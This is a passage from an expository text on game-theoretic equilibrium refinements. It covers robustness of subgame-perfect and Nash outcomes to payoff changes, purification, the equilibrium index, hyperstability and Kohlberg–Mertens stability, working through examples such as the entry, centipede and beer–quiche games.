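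But contractibility does not make the subgame-perfect outcome robust. If player 3 slightly prefers (−1, 2, 0), player 2 passes, so player 1 stops. If player 3 slightly prefers (2, −1, 0), player 2 stops, and player 1 passes if their payoff when player 2 stops is raised from 0 to 0.001. No subgame-perfect outcome survives both changes. "Player 1 stops" does survive as a Nash outcome, because player 2 can threaten to pass and player 3 can threaten to choose (−1, 2, 0).

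### A structure theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria

Demichelis and colleagues also proved a counterpart of Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem. For any perfect-information tree, the graph of subgame-perfect equilibria in behavior strategies is homeomorphic to the space of terminal payoffs. This holds for all payoffs, including those with ties, without trembles.

The matching adds to each player's payoff at an ending the probabilities of that player's own choices on the path to it. For the deterrence game and its subgame-perfect equilibrium, this gives:

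| Ending | Original payoffs | Added | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **In, Fight** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **In, Accommodate** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

To recover the original game from the new payoffs, we start at the last node. Player 2's new payoffs there are 0 and 2, and the nearest probability vector is (0, 1), so player 2 accommodates. Subtracting these probabilities gives player 2's original payoffs, 0 and 1. Player 1 then compares 1 from Out with 3 from In, and the nearest probability vector is again (0, 1), so player 1 enters. Subtracting 1 from player 1's payoffs at both endings after In gives player 1's original payoffs.

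The same bonuses did not work for Nash equilibria, because two different equilibria in which player 1 plays Out could lead to the same sums, 0.5 and 1.5. Subgame perfection excludes both, because player 2's reply would not be optimal after entry. The only subgame-perfect reply that leads to 0.5 and 1.5 is to accommodate with certainty when both original payoffs are 0.5.

The graph has no edge like the one where Out stops being a Nash outcome. A subgame-perfect equilibrium can disappear only when some player, at a node on or off the equilibrium path, starts to prefer another action. At the payoffs where this switch occurs, the player is indifferent between the two actions, and randomizing between them leads continuously to the next equilibrium.

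For example, as player 2's payoff c from Fight rises and the other payoffs stay fixed, the equilibria form a single line with corners, and no branch ends. Below c = 1, player 2 accommodates and player 1 enters. At c = 1, the probability f of Fight can rise from 0 to 1/2 while player 1 enters. The probability p of entry can then fall from 1 to 0 while f stays at 1/2, and f can then rise to 1 while player 1 stays out. Above c = 1, player 2 fights and player 1 stays out.

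We still get a homeomorphism if we add only a small fraction of each probability, such as a thousandth, so an arbitrarily small deformation turns the projection onto the payoffs into a one-to-one matching. This is impossible for payoff tables in general, because a table can have three regular equilibria, which form three layers over the nearby payoffs, and a small deformation cannot stop these layers from overlapping. A perfect-information tree has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium at generic payoffs, so it has only one layer.

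### When players are unsure of each other's payoffs

So far, all players have known the changed payoffs. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, also studied games in which the payoffs are very likely to be the original ones but one player may know more about them than another. They proved that every pure Nash equilibrium is a limit of strict equilibria for some sequence of such games in which the probability of the original payoffs approaches one. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply, apart from duplicate strategies.

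Suppose that, with probability ε, the deterrence game has different payoffs. Player 1 then gets 2 from entering whatever player 2 does, and player 2 prefers to fight. Only player 1 knows which payoffs apply. In one equilibrium, player 1 enters only when the payoffs are different, so player 2 infers from an entry that fighting is better. The threat of a fight then deters player 1 from entering at the ordinary payoffs, however small ε is.

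This example requires player 1 to know more about player 2's payoffs than player 2 does. If each player has private information only about their own payoffs, and this information is independent across players, the ordinary player 2 accommodates and the equilibrium with Out does not survive. But Fudenberg and colleagues found that some equilibria that are not subgame perfect still survive when a player moves twice. Suppose player 1 can stop with (2, 2) or pass. Player 2 can then stop with (1, 1) or pass back to player 1, who chooses between (3, 3) and (0, 0). Backward induction leads to (3, 3). But if a rare type of player 1 likes passing and would choose (0, 0) at the end, player 2 can infer this type from a pass and stop. The ordinary player 1 then prefers to stop at once and get 2 instead of 1.

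These results require only that some doubts support an equilibrium. Takahashi and Tercieux ask which outcomes survive all small doubts, including doubts about other players' payoffs. In perfect-information trees with no chance moves, where no player gets the same payoff at two different endings, only the backward-induction outcome survives. The proof uses the facts that an outcome survives if its component has a nonzero index and that every surviving outcome comes from a proper equilibrium.

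The outcome survives, but the strategies that produce it may not. In their example, player 1 can stop with (2, 2) or pass to player 2, who chooses (1, 1) or (3, 0). Under backward induction, player 2 would choose (1, 1), so player 1 stops. The perturbed game makes two changes, which both occur with probability ε: player 1 always wants to pass, and player 2's payoffs from the two replies are 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 0. If the ordinary player 1 never passed, player 2 would choose the second reply, and the ordinary player 1 would then want to pass. In equilibrium, the ordinary player 1 passes with probability ε/(1 − ε), and player 2 gives each reply probability 1/2. As ε falls to 0, player 1 almost always stops, but player 2 still chooses each reply half the time instead of always choosing the first, as subgame perfection requires.

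### Random shocks at every ending

Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, add a private random shock to each player's payoff at every ending. The shocks are independent across players and endings and are occasionally large. A profile is purifiable if it is a limit of equilibria for some sequence of shock distributions that converges to zero.

If no player moves more than once on any path, then at generic payoffs only the backward-induction profile is purifiable, and it is a limit for every such sequence. In the deterrence game, suppose the shocks make fighting better for player 2 with probability 0.01. Player 1's decision to enter carries no information about player 2's shocks, so player 2 fights an entry with probability 0.01, and the ordinary player 1 gets an expected payoff of 1.98 from entering. The equilibria with Out survive every small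 change that all players know about, but they do not survive these shocks.

With repeated moves, Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect can be purifiable. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe's example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass. Here is a short version with a simplified shock:

| Ending | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Player 1 stops at once | 1, 0 |
| Player 2 stops | 0, 2 |
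| Player 1 stops at the second turn | 3, 1 |
| Everyone passes | 2, 4 |

By backward induction, each player would stop at every turn. Suppose that with probability ε, player 1's payoff if everyone passes is 10 instead of 2, and only player 1 knows this. Player 2 is indifferent between stopping and passing if player 1 will pass again with probability 1/3, since 1 + 3/3 = 2. In one equilibrium, the unusual player 1 always passes, the ordinary one passes at the first turn with probability 2ε/(1 − ε), and player 2 passes with probability 1/3. The ordinary player 1 gets 1 from either choice at the first turn. In the limit as ε falls to 0, player 1 stops at once, but player 2 would still pass with probability 1/3, so the limiting strategies are not subgame perfect.

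Bhaskar and Stinchcombe show that every purifiable profile in the centipede game produces the backward-induction outcome. The backward-induction profile is purifiable, but not for every sequence of shocks. If each player's shocks have the same distribution at every ending, it is the only purifiable profile, and every such sequence of shocks leads to it. When player 2 is likely to stop, a shock to the last ending affects player 1's first choice much less than an equally large shock to the first ending does, so a pass is weak evidence that player 1 will pass again.

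Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris had earlier studied games without a final period in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (2012). They used shocks that arrive one move at a time and are seen only by the player about to move. One of their examples repeats a version of the deterrence game with a new entrant in each period. The incumbent gets 1 if the entrant stays out, 0 from accommodating and −c from fighting, and discounts future payoffs by a factor δ close to 1. Each entrant sees only what happened in the previous period.

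Without shocks, the incumbent can fight every entry with probability 1/2, which makes entrants indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrants can then enter with probability p after a fight or no entry, and with the higher probability p + c/(δ(1 + c)) after accommodation. This gap makes the incumbent indifferent between fighting and accommodating. With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.56, so there is a continuum of equilibria, one for each p from 0 to about 0.44.

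None of these equilibria is purifiable. The next entrant will see only the incumbent's current reply, so earlier events do not affect the incumbent's incentives. With shocks, the incumbent almost always has a single best reply, so that reply cannot depend on them. Each entrant then faces the same chance of a fight whatever happened in the previous period. The entrant also almost always has a single best choice, so its choice cannot depend on whether the incumbent fought or accommodated. Fighting therefore deters no one, and for small enough shocks the incumbent always accommodates and every entrant enters.

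## 1997 to 2026: outcomes that survive in every equivalent description of the game

Backward induction eliminates Out in the deterrence game but not in the entry game. In the entry game, Out is subgame perfect because, after In, both players may go right. Out also survives every small change to the terminal payoffs there, but not small changes to the payoff table.

Merge player 1's two plans that begin with Out, and pay player 2 a bonus of δ for planning to go left when player 1 stays out:

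| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 + δ | 2, 2 |
| **In, left** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In, right** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

"In, right" gives player 1 at most 1, so player 1 never uses it in equilibrium. If p is the probability of "In, left", going left instead of right gains player 2

δ(1 − p) + p.

If δ is positive, this is positive for every p, so player 2 goes left and player 1 enters to get 3. Even a bonus of 0.001 eliminates Out. As in the deterrence game, no choice of terminal payoffs can produce such a bonus.

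Since no equilibrium remains near Out, its component has index 0. A negative bonus gives the same index. At δ = −0.01, two equilibria lie near Out, and their indices sum to 0. The one with index +1 has player 1 staying out and player 2 strictly preferring right. In the one with index −1, player 2 goes left with probability 2/3 and player 1 chooses "In, left" with probability about 0.0099. The remaining component of the original game, where player 1 enters and both go left, is a strict equilibrium with index +1.

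### Drawing the same game differently

We can also undermine Out by drawing a different tree, without changing any payoffs. This avoids a bonus that may seem artificial because player 2 never carries out the plan it rewards.

Suppose player 1 first chooses between Out and Continue. After Continue, player 1 chooses left, right or a lottery. The lottery ends the game with the payoffs of Out with probability 3/4 and leads to left with probability 1/4. If the game has not ended, player 2 then moves without knowing whether player 1 chose left, right or the lottery. The lottery adds nothing new, since player 1 could already choose Out with probability 3/4 and Continue followed by left with probability 1/4.

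The lottery is worth at least 1.5 to player 1 and going right at most 1, so player 1 never goes right after Continue. Player 2 can infer this and goes left. Player 1 then gets 3 by continuing and going left, so Out is not subgame perfect in this tree.

The argument uses forward induction, which means inferring a player's plans from what the player has already given up. Player 1 gives up a payoff of 2 by entering, and only going left could make that worthwhile.

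Kohlberg and Mertens argued in 1986 that a solution should not depend on such differences in presentation. They called two games equivalent if their normal forms become the same after removing strategies that duplicate other pure or mixed strategies. A component of equilibria is hyperstable if, in every equivalent game, every small enough change to the payoff table leaves an equilibrium near that component. The outcome Out in the entry game fails this test even in the game's own payoff table.

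A component with a nonzero index survives in every equivalent game because, as Pahl notes, adding duplicates does not change the index. The same bound on payoff changes works for all these games. Some region around the component has no equilibria on its boundary, and at every profile on that boundary, some player can gain at least a fixed amount g by deviating. Changing each payoff by less than g/2 reduces that gain by less than g, so the player still gains by deviating, however many duplicates the game has. No equilibrium can therefore cross the boundary, so the signed count of equilibria inside stays the same.

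### A component with index 0 that survives in its own table

The converse took much longer to settle. Govindan and Wilson conjectured in 1997 that a component is robust if and only if its index is nonzero, but Hauk and Hurkens showed in 2002 that a component with index 0 can survive every small change to the payoffs in its own game's table. The remaining conjecture, which Pahl and Pimienta credit to both pairs, was that a component is hyperstable, meaning that it survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game, if and only if its index is nonzero.

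The next game shows why duplicates matter. Player 1 either stays out or enters in one of six ways. If player 1 enters, player 2 chooses A, B or C without knowing which way player 1 entered.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bet on A** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Bet on B** | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Bet on C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Bet against A** | 0, −2 | 1.2, −1 | 1.2, 0 |
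| **Bet against B** | 1.2, 0 | 0, −1 | 1.2, 0 |
| **Bet against C** | 1.2, 0 | 1.2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A bet on A pays more than 1 if player 2 chooses A with probability above 1/2, and a bet against A pays more than 1 if that probability is below 1/6. The same holds for B and C. So player 1 is willing to stay out exactly when all three probabilities lie between 1/6 and 1/2. The strategies of player 2 that satisfy this condition form a hexagon.

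Now give player 2 small bonuses α, β and γ for planning A, B and C when player 1 stays out. Only the differences between the bonuses matter, so we can set the smallest to zero. Player 1 can offset them by entering occasionally:

| Smallest bonus | Player 1's entries, relative to the probability of Out | Player 2's probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bet against C: β; bet on B: γ | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |
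| B | Bet against A: α; bet on B: α + γ | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| C | Bet on A: α; bet against C: α + β | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |

In the first row, for example, bets against C reduce player 2's payoff by exactly the bonus for B, and bets on B reduce it by exactly the bonus for C, so player 2 is indifferent between all three actions. Player 1 is indifferent between Out and the two bets, and does worse with any other bet. Small changes in the other cells shift these solutions slightly, but the solutions still cover every case. So every table close to this one has an equilibrium in which player 1 almost always stays out.

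The index of the component is nevertheless 0. If B and C have equal bonuses and A has none, there are two equilibria near Out. One is in the first row of the table above, and the other is its mirror image, with bets against B and on C, and probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Their Jacobians have determinants of opposite signs, so their indices cancel.

To eliminate the component, add two duplicates of Out and change the payoffs of the three copies slightly:

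| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out, first copy** | 1 + 7δ, 0 | 1 − 5δ, 0 | 1 − 5δ, δ |
| **Out, second copy** | 1, δ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Out, third copy** | 1 − 3δ, 0 | 1 + δ, δ | 1 + δ, 0 |

Player 1's best copy now depends on how likely player 2 is to choose A. The first copy is best if this probability is above 5/12, the third if it is below 1/4, and the second in between. Each copy gives player 2 a bonus for a different action, which leads to a contradiction in every case:

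- **Above 5/12:** The bonus is for C. The only bets that could tempt player 1 are those on A, against B and against C. None of them hurts player 2 more for choosing C than for choosing A, so player 2 never chooses A.
- **Between 1/4 and 5/12:** The bonus is for A. The bets that could tempt player 1 are those on or against B and C, which cost player 2 nothing at A. Player 2 therefore always chooses A.
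- **Below 1/4:** The bonus is for B. The bets that could tempt player 1 are those on B, on C and against A, and none of them hurts player 2 more for choosing B than for choosing A. Player 2 never chooses A, so player 1 bets against A instead of staying out.

At exactly 5/12, player 1 may mix the first two copies. The tempting bets then hurt player 2 only at B, so player 2 never chooses B and player 1 bets against B. At 1/4, the same happens with C. No equilibrium near Out is left, however small δ is. Duplicates make this possible because they let the bonuses change with player 2's strategy, whereas a single list of bonuses could not do this.

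### One bound for all equivalent games

In 2005 Govindan and Wilson proved that a component is uniformly hyperstable exactly when its index is nonzero. A component is hyperstable if every equivalent game has some safe size of payoff change. Uniform hyperstability is stronger because one safe size must work for all equivalent games. An earlier draft, *Characterization of Hyperstability*, presents the theorem as a generalization of one that von Schemde proved in 2004 for two-player games with an outside option.

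The difference between the two requirements matters for components with index 0. For such a component, the 2005 theorem provides an equivalent game in which some payoff change of less than 0.01 eliminates all nearby equilibria, and another in which some change of less than 0.001 does. But the second game might require more duplicate strategies than the first, and the number might keep growing as the changes shrink. Each equivalent game could then have its own threshold below which every payoff change leaves an equilibrium near the component, and the component would be hyperstable despite its index of 0.

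This does not happen in the six-bet game, because the same three copies of Out work for every small δ. Govindan and Wilson conjecture that it does happen in some finite games, which would mean the two requirements differ in general. For game trees with generic payoffs, *On Sustainable Equilibria* still listed the equivalence of hyperstability and nonzero index as a conjecture in 2020.

### The theorem for generic trees

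Pahl and Pimienta proved that, for any two-player tree with perfect recall and generic terminal payoffs, a component of Nash equilibria is hyperstable if and only if its index is nonzero. Only the terminal payoffs need to be generic, even though the test for hyperstability changes every entry of the payoff table.

The theorem relies on two familiar properties of generic payoffs: each component has a single outcome and contains equilibria at which every deviation from the path is strictly worse. The second property fails in the deterrence game when Out gives player 1 exactly 0. We do not need the theorem in that case, because slightly lowering the payoff from Out removes the equilibrium with Out, so that equilibrium has index 0 and is not hyperstable.

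The main idea of the proof is to make a large payoff change small by applying it only with small probability. Suppose that when player 1 stays out, player 2 still has to move with probability ε, in a changed version of the subgame that player 2 cannot distinguish from the real one. Near the component, player 1 rarely enters the real subgame either. Player 2's best reply depends on the relative likelihood of the two subgames, so the changed one can influence player 2 however small ε is. The payoff table, however, changes by only ε times the change in the subgame's payoffs.

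This removes the need for more duplicates as the changes shrink. One can first choose duplicates and large changes that eliminate the equilibria, then keep the same duplicates while reducing ε. The bonuses in the six-bet game work this way. Paying player 2 a bonus of δ for C when player 1 stays out is the same as calling on player 2 to move with probability δ and paying 1 for C.

Govindan and Wilson report that Pahl and Pimienta have also proved the theorem for any number of players, citing a 2026 manuscript in preparation. With more than two players, the off-path behavior that deters a deviation need not form a convex set like the hexagon above.

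The theorem replaces a test over infinitely many games with the calculation of one integer. Since the indices add up to +1, a generic tree always has at least one hyperstable component. A generic two-player tree with perfect information has exactly one, the component with the backward-induction outcome, because all others have index 0.

The index can still be difficult to find when the equilibria near a component are hard to compute. Pahl simplifies the problem for an isolated outcome that comes from players using all their actions. The method uses an auxiliary payoff table built from the players' enabling strategies. This table has an isolated equilibrium with the same index as the outcome, so the algebraic formula for payoff tables gives that index.

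### Changing strategies instead of payoffs

Kohlberg and Mertens also proposed a weaker test called strategic stability. It keeps the payoffs fixed but requires each player to give every pure strategy a small minimum probability, which can vary freely across strategies. A closed set of equilibria is strategically stable if, for all small enough minimums, the game with those minimums has an equilibrium near the set, and no smaller closed set within it has this property.

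Forced mistakes have the same effect as certain payoff changes. In the entry game, suppose player 1 must choose "In, left" with probability at least λ and "In, right" with probability at least ρ. If player 1 otherwise stays out, going left instead of right gains player 2

λ − 3ρ.

With λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.001, this is a bonus of 0.007 for going left. Player 2 goes left and player 1 enters as often as possible, so Out does not survive and is not stable.

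Mistakes cannot produce the payoff changes that eliminated Out in the six-bet game, because those changes gave each copy of Out a different bonus. If player 1 is forced to make certain bets occasionally, player 2 faces the same mistakes whichever copy of Out player 1 intended to choose. Since the component survives every small change to its original table, it also survives every pattern of small mistakes and therefore contains a stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense.

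This first definition was too weak: in some games, a stable set contained no sequential equilibrium. Mertens strengthened it in 1989. His definition counts the equilibria in a connected family of equilibria of the games with mistakes, using signs much as the index does, and requires the count to be nonzero. In the six-bet game the nearby equilibria cancel, so Out fails this test. Every set that passes contains a proper equilibrium, and hence a sequential equilibrium of any tree with that normal form.

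The signed count can be defined using different tools from topology. *Stable Outcomes of Generic Games in Extensive Form* proves that the main definitions select the same outcomes in trees with generic payoffs. A corollary gives a computational test that usually identifies these outcomes.

As *On Sustainable Equilibria* recalls, every component with a nonzero index contains a stable set in Mertens's sense. Some components with index 0 also contain stable sets, because stability requires surviving fewer payoff changes.

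In 2024, Dilmé introduced sequential stability, a weaker concept defined directly on the game tree. An outcome is sequentially stable if, under any small mistakes and payoff changes, the game still has an approximate equilibrium with a nearby outcome. Govindan and Wilson point out that every stable outcome is sequentially stable, but that Out in the entry game is sequentially stable and not stable.

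This is because player 1 chooses twice in that tree. If player 1 enters by mistake and expects player 2 to go right, player 1 can still deliberately go right. Most mistaken entries therefore lead to right, so it makes sense for player 2 to go right. If player 1 instead chooses between Out, left and right in a single step, mistaken moves to the left can be more than three times as likely as mistaken moves to the right. Player 2 then goes left, and Out does not survive. So sequential stability gives different answers for two trees that differ only in a duplicate strategy.

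### From robustness tests to axioms

These tests assume that a good prediction should survive small changes. In their axiomatic work, Govindan and Wilson start from principles about rational choice instead, and ask which equilibria satisfy them. A solution concept, in their sense, assigns to each finite game one or more solutions, each of which is a closed, connected set of Nash equilibria. They impose three axioms:

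- **Backward induction (B):** Each solution contains an equilibrium that is quasi-perfect in any tree with the given normal form.
- **Irrelevant strategies (D\*):** The solutions stay the same when we add certain dominated strategies that do not matter to anyone's decisions.
- **Irrelevant players (I\*):** The solutions for the original players stay the same when we add outsiders whose choices do not affect the original strategic problem.

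Van Damme introduced quasi-perfect equilibrium in 1984. It requires players at every information set to choose an action that is part of an optimal plan against opponents who make small mistakes, ignoring their own possible later mistakes. For generic payoffs, every sequential equilibrium is quasi-perfect. Govindan and Wilson would have preferred to use sequential equilibrium in the axiom, but their proof adds strategies and players, and the larger games may not be generic.

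Their main theorem is that Mertens's stability satisfies all three axioms and that, in trees with generic payoffs, every solution under another concept satisfying them contains a stable set. With such payoffs, each solution has a single outcome, so the axioms allow only stable outcomes.

The theorem does not show that the solution itself is a stable set. Govindan and Wilson had proved this stronger conclusion for two players in 2012 by also requiring that players never use weakly dominated strategies. With more players, adding this requirement does not strengthen the result.

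### How the axioms rule out the quiche outcome

In one of the two equilibrium outcomes of the beer–quiche game, player 1 always has quiche because player 2 would fight anyone who had beer. Govindan and Wilson treat the strong and weak types of player 1 as separate players. They give the weak player an extra strategy, which we can think of as a coin flip between beer and quiche with a small payoff penalty ε.

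After the coin flip, player 2's payoffs are what they would be if both types had flipped a fair coin. Player 2 should therefore still believe that a beer drinker is strong with probability 0.9. Everything the new strategy gives player 2 to consider could already arise in the original game. The weak player never uses the new strategy in equilibrium, so Axiom D\* requires the solutions to stay the same.

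In one tree for the enlarged game, the weak player first decides whether to have quiche and, if not, chooses between beer and the coin flip. At the quiche outcome, quiche gives the weak player 3 and beer gives at most 2, so the coin flip is better than beer if ε is below 1/2.

If player 2 sees beer unexpectedly, the cause is either the coin flip or a mistake by the strong player. In either case the drinker is strong with probability at least 0.9, so player 2 does not fight. The strong player then switches to beer. The enlarged game therefore has no sequential equilibrium with the quiche outcome, and Axiom B rules out that outcome.

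Additional players can also control beliefs about mistakes. Suppose two outsiders play a separate game in which the first normally opts out. The second must randomize to keep the first out, and will do so only if an unexpected move is M with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. If M forces the strong player to have beer and B forces the weak player to have beer, then forced beer by the strong player is twice as likely as forced beer by the weak player. Together with a suitable dominated strategy for the weak player, this again convinces player 2 that an unexpected beer drinker is probably strong.

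The general proof uses a larger version of this construction. If a solution contains no stable set, there is a continuous map for which a certain fixed-point problem cannot be solved. Govindan and Wilson design outsiders whose best replies approximate this map and whose beliefs match those of the original players. A quasi-perfect equilibrium of the enlarged game near the proposed solution would solve the fixed-point problem, so none exists.

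None of the axioms follows from the other two. Perfect equilibrium satisfies D\* and I\*, but in a centipede game it includes equilibria that backward induction excludes. I\* is needed for the version of the entry game in which player 1 chooses in one step. That tree has no proper subgames, so a concept can satisfy B and D\* and still include Out. I\* connects that tree to the two-step version, whose table has an extra duplicate of Out.

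### Why Govindan and Wilson prefer stability to a nonzero index

Govindan and Wilson prove that if a concept satisfies B and two stronger axioms, D and I, its solutions in trees with generic payoffs must be components with a nonzero index, once we merge duplicate pure strategies. Axiom D lets us add any weakly dominated strategies that leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however they affect the other players' preferences. Axiom I allows a similarly wider choice of outsiders.

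Axiom D requires the added strategies to be dominated. It would not be enough for the equilibrium outcomes to stay the same. In one of Govindan and Wilson's examples, a game has two equilibrium outcomes, one with payoffs (3, 6) and index +1, and the other with payoffs (4, 3) and index 0. Adding a move for player 1 leaves both outcomes unchanged but swaps their indices.

Even so, they consider Axiom D too strong, because it conflicts with admissibility, the principle that players should not use weakly dominated strategies. An example from Kohlberg and Mertens shows the conflict. Player 1 has only one strategy, Top, and player 2 gets 2 from either Left or Right. Now add Bottom, which is worse for player 1 whatever player 2 does:

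| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 never chooses Bottom, so every mixture of Left and Right is still an equilibrium with Top. But Left weakly dominates Right, because it gives player 2 a higher payoff if player 1 chooses Bottom by mistake. If player 2's payoffs after Bottom were instead 0 from Left and 1 from Right, Right would weakly dominate Left. Axiom D requires all three games to have the same solutions, so it is incompatible with admissibility.

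The only component of the enlarged game has index +1 and includes Top with Right. A concept that selects components with a nonzero index therefore accepts a weakly dominated choice here. Stability selects only Top with Left. Axiom D\* avoids the conflict because it allows us to add Bottom only if player 2 is indifferent between Left and Right against it, for example if both give player 2 a payoff of 2.

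Their other objection concerns beliefs. Players in a tree often have to interpret an unexpected move, and which outcomes seem reasonable depends on their interpretation. Forced mistakes change how likely each possible explanation is, but not players' preferences under that explanation. Arbitrary payoff changes can alter those preferences too. In the beer–quiche game, for example, player 2's payoffs after the coin flip must, under D\*, match those in a situation already possible in the original game. Under D they could be almost anything, so player 2's response to an unexpected beer might reveal nothing about the original game.

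Stability is harder to check, however, because it requires describing the equilibria for all small minimum probabilities and then calculating a topological property of the whole family. Govindan and Wilson call this "a forbidding task" and suggest shortcuts for applications. One can first eliminate dominated strategies repeatedly, apply forward induction and discard equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies. One can then look for a pattern of mistakes that eliminates a remaining outcome, as λ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.001 do for Out in the entry game. One such pattern is enough to reject an outcome, but failing to find one does not prove that the outcome is stable.
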